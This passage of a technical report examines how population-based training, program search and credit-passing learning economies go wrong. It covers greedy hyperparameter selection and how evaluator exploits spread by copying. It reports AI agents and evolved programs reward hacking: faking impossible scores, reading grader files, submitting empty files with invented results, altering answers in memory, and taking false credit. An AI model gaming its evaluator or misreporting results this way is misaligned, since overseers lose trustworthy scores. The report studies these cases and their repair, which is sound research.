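Low diversity isn't always harmful. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) trained agents on one task after another and measured how much they retained. Its PBT population, which did not alter settings, had the least varied behaviour of three population methods on six of eleven tasks. Those six included the tasks where the PBT population retained more than any other reinforcement-learning method.

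### Selecting weights by how fast they improve

Dalibard and Jaderberg's 2021 fix, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups that use different fitness measures. One group greedily runs ordinary PBT on the current score. Each of the others is a parent group that supplies weights to the next group in the chain. Extra workers called evaluators connect the groups.

1. An evaluator copies the weights of an agent in a parent group.
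2. It copies the hyperparameters of the best agent in the next group.
3. It trains with this combination and records the learning curve. The faster the curve rises, the higher the fitness of the parent agent.
4. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than the agent whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that agent takes over the evaluator's weights.

A parent agent with a high learning rate can do well under this rule even if its current score is poor. Its weights may improve quickly once the evaluator trains them at a lower rate, and this gain now counts towards its fitness.

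A network with a low score usually improves faster than one with a high score, so comparing their learning curves takes some care. FIRE PBT finds the point where the lower curve reaches the other's starting score. From there, it follows both curves for the same number of steps and compares the best scores they reach. This assumes that, of two networks with similar performance and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

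On ImageNet, networks trained with FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5% accuracy, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule and well above PBT's 71.7%. On two simulated-robot tasks, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final scores than both PBT and random search, but each method had only three runs. The method has a large overhead, since 18 of the 50 workers in the ImageNet experiments served as evaluators.

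FIRE PBT replaces one local signal, the current score, with another, the rate of improvement. This rate can mislead selection just as a high early score can, because a network may improve quickly and then stall. Doulazmi and colleagues consider the assumption that faster improvement leads to better final performance "quite strong" and prefer to let some agents train for longer before comparing them.

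### Groups that evolve at different speeds

MF-PBT splits the 32 agents into four groups of eight. The fastest group runs selection every million steps, and the others every 10, 25 and 50 million. Within each group, the top two agents replace the bottom two, as in ordinary PBT. The agents ranked third and fourth continue unchanged, and those ranked fifth and sixth can be replaced by better agents from other groups.

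Transfers between groups depend on whether the slower or faster group has the higher-scoring agent. If an agent from a slower group outscores one from a faster group, the fast group has probably been greedy, so it copies both the weights and the hyperparameters of the slow agent. If the fast agent scores higher, the slow group copies only its weights and combines them with the hyperparameters of its own best agent, because the fast agent's hyperparameters may have spread through short-term gains.

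The slowest group has only 20 rounds of selection in a billion steps. Even if every round multiplied the learning rate by 0.8, the rate would end at about 1/90 of its starting value. The fastest group could lower it that far in 20 million steps.

MF-PBT had the highest score on all five tasks at both 50 million and a billion steps. At a billion steps, it scored 23,793 on Humanoid, 34% above random search, and 9,545 on Walker2D, about two and a half times PBT's score. In a longer run on Humanoid, the best lineage's learning rate rose briefly and then fell slowly in the slow groups, and the fast groups lowered it sharply near the end. Greedy tuning is useful at that stage because little training remains for it to hold back.

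The migration rule seems to matter. Doulazmi and colleagues compared it with a version in which hyperparameters always migrate with the weights, and with four groups that never exchange anything. The original rule outperformed both alternatives during training and at the end, though the paper reports this only as learning curves.

Simply lengthening the interval between selection rounds may account for much of the improvement in final scores. When ordinary PBT ran with 32 agents at each of the four intervals, most of the versions with longer intervals beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. MF-PBT matched or beat all four versions and usually learned faster, so its main practical advantage may be that users don't need to know the best interval in advance.

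FIRE PBT and MF-PBT have not been compared directly. Doulazmi and colleagues left out FIRE PBT because it had no public code, its description omitted important details, and its ImageNet experiment needed too many resources to repeat. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* tested an implementation of FIRE PBT with a population of eight, and it ranked last among the five earlier PBT variants tested. This was probably because its groups were too small, so the result is weak evidence about FIRE PBT at its intended size. The study did not test MF-PBT, which also needs enough agents to divide into groups.

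Its own method uses one small population and an interval that starts at 1% of the training budget. Whenever progress stalls, the method restarts and doubles the interval. Half the networks begin again with random weights, and the others keep their old weights, shrunk and mixed with noise. Across eight tasks, the method clearly beat earlier variants whose intervals had not been tuned. Keeping the interval constant made the results substantially worse in tests on four of the tasks. The best interval for the earlier variants again depended on the task, with long intervals working better on Humanoid and short ones on Hopper.

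### Mutation rates that shrink towards zero

Researchers in evolutionary computation ran into a similar problem long before PBT, when they let programs inherit their own mutation rate. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied it in populations of 3,600 self-copying computer programs in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*. They first held the mutation rate fixed and tried 15 values. A rate of about 4.6 mutations per copy worked best in the long run. But before generation 50, the lowest rate they tried, one mutation per 100,000 copies, gave the highest fitness.

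They then let the rate evolve, and it ended far below the optimum whether it started above or below. In populations that started above the optimum, the rate fell past it and kept falling. Fitness, measured in powers of ten, averaged 14.5 at the best fixed rate, but only 4.6 when the rate evolved from a high start and 1.2 when it evolved from a low one.

Most mutations are harmful, so a program that copies itself exactly keeps its fitness. To test whether this explained the decline, Clune and colleagues had programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs without mutation won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations, even though they could never improve.

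The effect depends on how long a lineage must wait for a useful mutation. In an environment where every improvement was easy to reach, evolved mutation rates came close to the optimum. They fell far below it when a program had to pass through several worse versions before reaching a better one. In that harder setting, a lineage with a quarter of the optimal mutation rate took over in 24 of 250 contests. When the researchers started one member of the opposing lineage already past the worse versions, the low-rate lineage took over in none. A lower mutation rate also lengthens the wait for the next useful mutation, which favours still lower rates.

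*Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar et al., 2022) fixes this by scoring each mutation rate on the best change it produces instead of the average. The method assigns each rate to a group of solutions and mutates every member of the group at that rate.

The reason this works is easiest to see for very small mutations. Let f be the error that the search tries to reduce, x a solution, σ the mutation rate (here the size of the random change), and q the number of solutions in the group. For small σ, f is nearly a straight slope around x, so the change in error is approximately normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖∇f(x)‖, where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the steepness of the slope. The expected changes are then

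- average change: 0
- best change among q mutations: −c σ‖∇f(x)‖

where c is positive for any group of at least two and is about 1.54 for a group of ten. A negative change is an improvement, so raising σ slightly above zero always improves the expected best result. It does nothing for the average, and at larger σ the average usually gets worse because most big mutations do harm. Selecting on the average therefore tends to drive σ to zero, while selecting on the best keeps it positive.

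On standard test functions, the rates this method chose stayed close to those from a compute-intensive search that looked 100 generations ahead. A version that used the average did worse. The method failed on MountainCar, a control task where rewards are so rare that most groups give no information about their rate. On image classification, an older rule of thumb beat it.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the collapse by judging each mutation rate on the best result in its group, without waiting longer to judge it. This might not work for learning rates in PBT, because a lower learning rate can raise every score in a group over the next interval, including the best. It seems more promising to credit a setting with the best result that any of its descendants eventually reaches, as *Iterated Population Based Training* does when it chooses settings after a restart.

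### Whether this is reward hacking

The studies call this failure greediness or premature convergence, and there are good reasons not to call it reward hacking. An agent with a low learning rate really is better at the task when the program measures it. Fresh test episodes would confirm its score, and the designers would want to keep it if training stopped there. On Walker2D, PBT's choices look sensible at 50 million steps and poor only at a billion.

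The designers of a billion-step run want the best model at the end, and the score after a million steps is only a proxy for that. A setting that spreads because it raises the early score but makes the final model worse fits this report's definition of reward hacking. The copying test is easy to apply to a low learning rate, because the rate spreads with the agents that score well.

The removal test is harder to apply here because removing one agent with a low learning rate would probably change little. The program keeps multiplying learning rates by 0.8, so another such agent would soon appear. The harm comes from the low rate itself, so a fair test would have to keep low rates out of the whole population early in training. The experiments with fixed settings on HalfCheetah and Walker2D come close to this, and PBT did better in them when it could not change the learning rate or the entropy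 cost.

It seems reasonable to call this a mild form of reward hacking, as long as designers don't treat it as a flaw in the evaluator. Scoring each agent on 5,000 episodes instead of 512 would measure its current ability more precisely but still favour the agent that settles too early.

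## Variants that exploit the evaluator and spread by copying

An exploit of the evaluator spreads because of a false score, unlike a learning rate that falls too soon, which spreads because of true scores. A model training alone has to run into a flaw in the evaluator repeatedly before training reinforces the exploit. In a population, one variant only has to find the flaw once, and each copy of it starts with the exploit already in place.

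### How fast one exploit takes over

In the earlier example of 32 PBT agents, a lineage that always ranked first took over in six rounds. An exploit spreads at the same pace if it always puts its carriers first and their clones always inherit it. If n agents carry the exploit now, the number after the next round is

n + min(n, 8, 32 − n)

Each carrier gets at most one clone, a round makes only eight clones, and only 32 − n agents are left to convert.

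PBT copies agents by rank, so the formula for an exploit's spread does not include the size of the false score. An exploit that puts an agent slightly ahead of agents that don't use it spreads as fast as one that multiplies the agent's score by a billion, but the smaller gain is much harder to notice. A real breakthrough would follow the same curve, so rapid spread is not evidence of cheating.

Inheritance is often less reliable than this. PBT copies weights exactly, but in program search a language model rewrites the code and may break the exploit by accident. If half of all clones lose it, the number of carriers levels off at around 28 after about eleven rounds. From then on, each round produces about four clones without the exploit, and the next round overwrites them. The exploit cannot die out, because the original carrier always ranks first and nothing overwrites it.

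Islands slow the spread much more. If the 32 agents are split into four islands of eight, and each island clones its top two over its bottom two, an exploit fills its own island in four rounds (1, 2, 4, 6, then 8 copies). It can't spread further until the islands exchange members. If the islands form a ring and send their best agent to both neighbours every 50 rounds, an exploit that appears just after one exchange reaches the last island at round 100 and fills it by round 103. Genuine improvements are delayed just as long, but the delay gives people time to notice the problem and leaves clean lineages from which to restart.

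In practice, an exploit can spread quickly. In the circle-packing searches of Ishibashi and colleagues, a top-scoring exploit could reach all five islands within two exchanges, or 100 programs. Their settings cap each island at five programs. If the selection rule is applied to each island separately, the top fifth is a single program, and one program with a false score would supply 70% of the parents on its island.

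Some systems never overwrite variants. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and stores every version that can still edit code. A version's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its score and falls as it accumulates children. Suppose the tenth version stored has an exploit that doubles its score relative to the others, and its descendants inherit the exploit. Ignoring the penalty for children, if X versions have the exploit and Y do not, new versions join the two groups in the ratio 2X to Y, so X grows in proportion to Y². Starting from 1 and 9, the groups reach about 30 and 50 by the time the archive holds 80. The exploit is then in more than a third of the archive, though the lineages without it survive. With no advantage, the tenth version's lineage would have reached about eight.

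### Circle packing with and without a filter

Ishibashi and colleagues measured how often exploits arise in a real search. In their system, Vesper, a coding agent reads, edits and tests a program over many steps before submitting it. They ran each condition twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) per run.

In half of the conditions, a second agent inspected each program after scoring and judged whether it solved the packing problem or exploited the evaluator. Vesper barred programs flagged as exploits from becoming parents. The researchers also varied whether the coding agents could query a database of earlier attempts.

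| Model | Filter | Access to earlier attempts | Programs per run | Flagged | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | Yes | 742 | | Above 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | No | 452 | | Above 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | On | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
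| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | On | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Off | Yes | 90 | | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Off | No | 110 | | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

Scores above ten billion are impossible because the sum of the 26 radii cannot exceed about 2.88. The circles don't overlap, so their total area, πΣr², is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is at most √(26Σr²), and so at most √(26/π) ≈ 2.88. After the unfiltered runs, the researchers discarded every score above 3, which no valid packing can reach. A false score of 2.7 would have survived this cut-off, but none of the unfiltered runs reported a best score like that, so any exploits the cut-off missed must have scored below the best packings.

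In Ishibashi and colleagues' results, filtering did not raise the stronger model's best valid score. Without access to earlier attempts, the score was the same with and without the filter. With access, it was lower with the filter on. They nevertheless conclude that filtering improved the stronger model's search, because only sound programs could become parents. The weaker model did worse with the filter in both comparisons. They attribute this to the filter using tokens that could have gone to new programs, but the weaker model produced only 3% to 8% fewer programs with the filter on. With two runs per condition, chance is at least as good an explanation.

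The filter may still help in ways that this measure doesn't capture. The scores are close to the best known packings, so there was little room for improvement. The table also records the best valid program found at any point in either run, so the figure stays the same if an exploit takes over after the search has found a good packing, even though the rest of the run is wasted. By the removal test, the exploits did no measurable damage here, as long as someone threw out the impossible scores at the end, since otherwise the search would have returned a worthless program.

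The cut-off at 3 also used far fewer resources on this task than the reviewing agent did. Runs of the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with the reviewing agent than without it, while comparing a score with a known limit takes almost no computation. But many engineering problems have no known limit, and for those a reviewer may be the only practical defence.

With the filter on, a flagged program could not have a flagged parent. The stronger model must therefore have found exploits repeatedly, on average 26 times per run in one condition and 92 in the other, unless the reviewer had missed the same exploit in the parents. In the unfiltered runs, nobody counted the exploits or traced their descendants. The programs with impossible scores probably had many offspring, because the system strongly favours top scorers as parents, but this is an inference.

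The flagged share was twice as high when agents could read about earlier attempts. This may be chance, but a shared record gives exploits a second way to spread, because an agent could learn a trick from a program on another island without descending from it. Vesper stores only programs that pass the review, so this could happen only if the reviewer missed some exploits.

The difference between the two models looks real. The weaker one produced about 376 programs across its four filtered runs, and at a rate of 7.8% about 29 of them would have been exploits. The weaker model was also the reviewer, so it might have missed some, but its unfiltered runs contained no impossible scores either. Two models are too few to support the broader claim that exploits increase in proportion to capability.

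*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, including one in which an agent exploited its reward function. The agent was playing the dungeon game NetHack and had to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. It appeared to succeed 40% of the time, but it had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that caused hallucinations. Other monsters then changed appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, which satisfied the reward function. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

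### Cases where the exploit was inherited

The clearest example of inheritance comes from an experiment by Wilke and colleagues (2001), which Dharna and colleagues retell. The researchers wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy faster, so they tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying during the test. The exploit must have been inherited, since it raised the copying rate across the population and could only spread through offspring.

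In that experiment the exploited evaluator was a filter, much like the one in Vesper. A filter removes the exploits it recognises and lets the others reproduce. If the same filter stays in place for a long search, selection will favour programs that cheat in ways it misses. The share of programs it flags could then fall while cheating becomes more common.

Rainbow Teaming, a more recent case, tests the safety of language models by searching for prompts that make them give unsafe answers. It mutates prompts and keeps the best in a MAP-Elites archive, a grid in which a new prompt replaces the one in its cell only if its fitness is higher. In the first version, a prompt's fitness was the probability a classifier assigned to the model's answer being unsafe.

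Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that mutation produced strange prompts unlike the classifier's training data, and that the classifier began to label safe answers as unsafe. The search favoured these prompts, and they filled the archive even though they were useless as attacks. New prompts are made by mutating those in the archive, so later prompts very likely inherited the exploit, although Samvelyan did not describe individual lineages.

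The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares candidates instead of scoring each one, and Samvelyan reports that the judge was harder to fool. One likely reason is that a prompt with a false score of 0.99 can keep its cell indefinitely, because almost no other prompt can beat that score. If a judge compares each new prompt with the current occupant, a prompt that won by fooling the judge has to fool it again at every challenge. A prompt that fools the judge reliably would still keep its cell.

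Inheritance can also build an exploit gradually. Bird and Layzell (2002) evolved circuits that were supposed to produce a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors, which normally set the frequency. To give evolution a starting point, their score rewarded any measurable output, even noise. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating wildly. It was working as a radio receiver, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to pass as a stable output. Bird and Layzell explain that the score rewarded amplifiers. Evolution could therefore keep and improve circuits that amplified noise, although the aim was to build an oscillator.

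An exploit can also spread without any individual being copied. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small controller inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws each new batch of controllers around a weighted average of the best previous ones. Some controllers moved in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. This worked only because the imitation was inaccurate, and Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a strategy will fail in the real game. Once several of the best controllers share an exploit like this, the average shifts towards it, and CMA-ES draws most of the next batch near the new average.

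### Cases where inheritance is uncertain

In other cases, researchers report exploits without saying whether later variants inherited them. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, gave Dharna and colleagues a list of exploits his team had seen. Programs changed their own input data, returned the wrong type of number, or produced degenerate outputs that the scoring code handled badly. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. Novikov thinks that evolving executable code is especially prone to such exploits because a program can interfere with the system that scores it.

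In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes came from scoring steps that relied on cheap, unreliable language models. Others came from checks that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative. If the evaluator checks only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them.

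The general description of these loopholes doesn't establish whether descendants inherited them, but the usual way of running AlphaEvolve on these problems would make inheritance easy. Each program in the population is a search method with a fixed time limit, and its score depends on how far it can improve the best construction found so far. That construction is passed on separately from the code. If an invalid construction receives a falsely high score, later programs will start from it even if neither they nor their ancestors exploit the evaluator. Parallel searches that share their best constructions would spread the error without exchanging any programs.

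The Darwin Gödel Machine is an uncertain case for a different reason. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used it to reduce hallucination, in which a language model makes things up. Some agents scored highly without solving the problem, and they did so more often when the researchers did not hide the checking functions. One lineage may have passed an exploit down, or several agents may have found it independently. The system's main results look sounder, because the best agent evolved on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, also improved on a different benchmark. It solved 28.9% of the tasks there, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. An exploit specific to SWE-bench would not have produced that gain.

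Exploits can also target the system that keeps a population diverse. ACES, another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, generates programming puzzles to fill an archive with every combination of ten programming skills. One language model writes each puzzle, and another reads the code and labels the skills it requires. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the writing model added code comments that listed skills as required when the puzzle didn't need them. The labelling model repeated these errors, and the archive filled with simple, mislabelled puzzles.

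The false signal here was the label, which determined where a puzzle was stored. A grid like this is meant to keep unusual variants from being crowded out, but it works only if the labels are right, because a mislabelled puzzle can take an empty cell without competing. It is unclear from the account whether the model copied the trick from earlier puzzles or came up with it each time. The researchers fixed the problem by removing the comments before giving the code to the labelling model.

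### Repairing the evaluator

The ACES fix limits what a variant can show the evaluator, while other repairs limit what it can see or change. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 language models as agents on multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to find certain records in a large log file, but it found a file meant only for the grading program and copied the answers from it. When Thaman removed access to that file, the same agent solved the task properly. In another task, an agent read the code that checked submissions and saw that the code never opened the required model file, so the agent submitted an empty file with invented results.

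Simple changes of this kind cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without lowering task success. That implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The tests involved single agents and no copying. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

For a single agent, this is a large improvement. A population needs a much lower rate, because one exploit is enough to start a takeover. Suppose a search produces 452 programs, as one of the unfiltered Vesper runs did, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of containing an exploit. The chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.992⁴⁵², or about 97%. To bring that below 5%, the rate per program would have to be less than about one in 8,800. On these assumptions, the repair would delay the first exploit from around the 15th program to around the 125th, a small delay in a long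 search.

Repairs that rule out a whole type of exploit are therefore more useful in a population than ones that make it rarer. If the scoring program runs outside the candidate's reach, the candidate can't alter the correct answer in memory, however many variants the search produces. Similarly, an exact check can replace a test at separate points. For one family of constructions, Georgiev and colleagues had an AI system derive a formula for the size and compared it with the measured sizes. In one case they also produced a proof that a computer could check, but this was only possible for fairly simple proofs. They had to check the proofs for harder constructions of the same kind by hand, which would be far too slow for scoring every program in a search.

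Designers who fix an evaluator in the middle of a run also have to deal with variants that have already gained from the flaw. PBT measures every agent again in each round, so the corrected evaluator takes effect at the next ranking. Program search usually scores each program once and keeps that score, so a program with an old score of ten billion would stay at the top of the database and continue to be used as a parent after the fix. The designers would need to rescore the whole archive with the corrected evaluator, including any stored constructions that new programs use as starting points.

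## Learning systems whose parts pay each other for credit

When many parts work on one problem, a part can also gain by tampering with the record of who contributed. Lenat reported an early case in *EURISKO* (1983). His program, also called EURISKO, searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. It designed a fleet that won a national war-game tournament in 1981, and a new design won in 1982 after the rules changed.

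Each heuristic in EURISKO had a number called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, and a higher Worth was one reason to run a heuristic before others. H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see at first what was so good about it. Close monitoring showed that whenever the program produced a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.

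This was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code and could have changed any safeguard. Lenat's solution was a protected "meta-level", a small amount of code that no heuristic could rewrite. In another bug, a machine-made heuristic recommended eliminating all machine-made heuristics. By luck, it was among the first that EURISKO eliminated, which ended the problem.

H59 meets the copying test because false credit strengthened it. In his account of the bug, Lenat doesn't say how much useful work it displaced. Protecting the record doesn't determine how much credit each real contributor should get.

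### The bucket brigade

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) proposed that rules in a learning system should pay each other. The system contains many simple rules, each with a condition and an action. The action posts a message, which may satisfy the conditions of other rules. Every rule has a strength, which estimates its usefulness and also serves as its money. When one rule pays another, the program subtracts from the first rule's strength and adds to the second's.

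1. The program finds all rules whose conditions match the current messages.
2. Each of these rules bids c × r × s, where s is its strength, r measures how specific its condition is, and c is a constant such as 1/8.
3. The highest bidders act, and the program subtracts each winner's bid from its strength.
4. It divides that bid equally among the rules whose messages satisfied the winner's condition.
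5. If the environment pays a reward, all rules active at that moment receive equal shares.

Suppose rule A pays 6 to act, rule B then pays A 8, and B receives a reward of 10. A and B each gain 2, and the rules before A gain the other 6, so the gains add up to the reward. A earns its gain for creating the conditions for B to act, even though the reward arrives after A has acted, and the program doesn't need to record the whole sequence.

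The gains of 2 would not last. A rule that earns more than it bids grows stronger and bids more next time. If its income is steady, its strength settles where its bid equals its income. B's bid therefore rises towards 10, and A's bid follows. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) reports this for a related system in a small maze, where all bids converged to the reward of 100.

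Credit moves back only one step per run, so a rule that acts n steps before the reward receives its share only after about n runs. Holland's remedy is a general rule that stays active throughout a plan. It receives part of the reward at the end, and the next time the plan begins, it passes credit to the rule that started the plan.

Holland also considers a "parasite", a rule that sends B the right message without preparing the situation that B needs. B usually cannot act afterwards, so the parasite pays its bid, receives nothing and weakens. This protection depends on the parasite not acting at the same time as A, a case Holland mentions but leaves aside. In that case, his formula would split B's payment of 8 equally between A and the parasite. A would pay 6 and receive 4, while a parasite that bid 3 would gain 1. A's strength would fall until it bid only 4, and a rule that starts a worse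 plan, worth 5, could then outbid it.

### A rule that credits itself

Suppose the system also has a rule C that increases its own strength by 1 in every run, with no other rule paying for it. After 100 runs, C has gained 100 credits without contributing anything. If the program removes only rules that run out of credit, it will never remove C, and if it copies rules that have a lot of credit, C will multiply.

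C could survive like this for a long time without doing much harm, but it becomes harmful when it competes for a place in the chain. Once competition has raised bids to match income, an honest rule in B's place can pay at most 10. If C takes that place and earns a reward of only 9.5, it can still pay up to 10.5, because it adds 1 of its own. C outbids B, and the group earns 9.5 per run instead of 10, so C meets the removal test as well.

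### Conservation of credit

The first fix is to stop parts of the system from creating credit out of nothing. Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), introduced Prototypical Self-referential Associating Learning Mechanisms (PSALMs). Their agents can create, connect and modify other agents and transfer credit, so the system learns how to assign credit as well as how to act.

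According to Kwee and colleagues, PSALMs were the first such systems to conserve total credit, meaning that apart from external reward and consumption, an agent can gain only what another loses. Kwee and colleagues say that Holland's system lacked this rule, so money could appear out of nothing and cause inflation. The payments between A and B above balance, but money can enter in other ways, such as through the new rules they describe, which replace bankrupt ones and start with their own money.

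Conservation stops C from creating 1 credit per run, but C may still be able to take 1 from A. The total then stays the same, but A is worse off and C again survives without contributing. Kwee and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, acknowledge a weakness of this kind in PSALM3, whose agents could steal money and use it for a time without helping the system.

### Property rights in the Hayek machine

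Eric Baum's Hayek machine adds rules about ownership. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which each agent is a small program with its own wealth. One agent at a time owns the "world", meaning the right to act on the problem and collect any reward.

In each auction, every agent simulates its own actions and estimates the value of the result. It bids that estimate, or everything it has if the estimate exceeds its wealth. The highest bidder pays the current owner, acts, and collects any reward plus the winning bid in the next auction. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

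An agent that becomes rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself. The parent pays the child's starting capital out of its own wealth and later receives about a tenth of the child's profit. The program removes agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital and returns their remaining wealth to their parents. Whether an agent multiplies therefore depends on its profit, and new agents add no money to the system.

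Baum and Durdanovic argue that if everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary and money is conserved, then a new agent can profit only by increasing what the world pays to the whole system. Its profit must come from either the world or other agents, and no other agent will accept a loss. In such a system, a part that met the copying test could not meet the removal test, at least if the reward measured what the designers wanted. However, the argument assumes that agents make only profitable trades, and Hayek's agents begin as random code. Baum and Durdanovic hoped that agents making bad trades would go broke, leaving sensible ones.

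Baum and Durdanovic also ran Hayek with these rules broken. When new agents received money from outside, or when a bug created money, agents quickly came to live off it and stopped cooperating on the problems. Each agent also pays a small tax for every instruction it executes, and when the tax was too high, it drained money from the economy, which collapsed into essentially random agents. The paper describes these failures only briefly.

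A more specific result on property rights comes from runs that changed only the auction rule, making each agent's chance of winning proportional to its bid, as some work on Holland-style systems recommends. In these runs, the agents never solved block-stacking problems with more than six blocks.

Suppose two agents bid 8 and 2 for a world that agent A bought for 6. The lower bidder now wins one time in five. When it does, A loses 4, and an agent that expects little from the world gets to act on it. A cannot prevent this even by making the highest bid.

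Holland's equal sharing of rewards breaks property rights in another way. Any rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action made the result worse. Baum and Durdanovic compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because nobody owns it. Holland's remedy for long chains worsens the problem because it also rewards a rule for being active at the right moment.

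### Results on Blocks World

Their main test was Blocks World, in which a program has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks. The program earns n for copying a stack of n blocks, but only if it outputs "Done" when the copy is complete. A mistake earns nothing. Some methods received a function called NumCorrect, which counts the correct blocks from the bottom of the copy upwards. Where the paper specifies the number of colours, the results below are for problems with three.

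| Method | Help supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek | NumCorrect | Nearly all 100-block stacks; almost 90% of 200-block stacks in the best run |
| Hayek | None | Stacks of about 50 blocks |
| Neural network trained to predict reward | NumCorrect and the "Done" signal | Up to about 8 blocks |
| Neural network trained to predict reward | "Done" signal | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming | Varied | 70% of 3-block stacks, 30% of 4-block stacks |
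| Genetic programming | Varied, with the "Done" signal | 80% of 4-block stacks, 30% of 5-block stacks |
| Hill climbing on programs | Varied | About 4 blocks |

Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs by their total score, is an especially informative comparison because it used the same programming language as Hayek. Hayek's agents also divided the work in a useful way. Some cleared wrong blocks from the copy, around a thousand others each tried a different way of adding correct ones, and a few output "Done". Bids rose with NumCorrect, so the agent that made the most progress usually won the bidding.

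The gap may be smaller than it appears. Baum and Durdanovic ran these comparisons themselves, and their neural network saw only the top five blocks of each stack. Another researcher's planning program had solved a 100-block problem in 11 minutes, although that problem was simpler and the program knew the goal in advance.

Hayek was less successful on other puzzles. On Rubik's Cube it improved for a few days and then stopped, with about half the cube solved. On Rush Hour, where the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles at least once over many runs, while genetic programming solved none.

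Kwee and colleagues could not reproduce the later Hayek4 system's success on Blocks World. Their version usually got stuck at stacks of five blocks. When they installed five agents that together could solve any stack, the system reached stacks of 30 within 1,000 problems. Letting those agents create unmutated children made progress much slower, probably because the newcomers always won the auctions. Kwee and colleagues had changed several details, including the size of the reward, so their failure doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the two rules are not enough to make such an economy stable.

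### Second-price auctions

In Hayek, the winner pays its own bid, so it makes more profit by bidding just enough to win, and its best bid depends on what its rivals will bid. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second-price (Vickrey) auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose the world is worth 8 to an agent. If the highest rival bid is 6, any bid above 6 wins at a price of 6 and gains 2, while any bid below 6 gains nothing. If the highest rival bid is 9, the agent can win only by bidding above 9, and it would then lose 1. Bidding the true value of 8 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

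For the whole system, the right value to bid is the total reward the agents can expect if this agent acts now and the best agent acts at every later step. If all agents bid this value, the highest bidder is always the best choice. But agents don't know it in advance. An agent's gain from winning is

r + γb − p

where r is the immediate reward, b is the highest bid at the next step, p is the price paid now, and γ is a discount on later payments. The world's value to one agent therefore depends on how others bid later.

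Chang and colleagues prove that correct bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its bids while the others keep theirs. They do not prove that learning reaches this equilibrium, and bad equilibria also exist. For example, if the world is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, bids of 100 and 0 respectively form an equilibrium. The worse agent wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to replace it.

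Second prices can also break conservation of credit. In the formula, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If B bids 12 and the next bid is 8, A receives 12, B pays 8, and 4 credits are created. B can raise its bid without paying more, which makes A's action look more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They solve it by giving every agent a clone that can perform the same action. At the correct equilibrium, an agent and its clone bid the same amount, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal.

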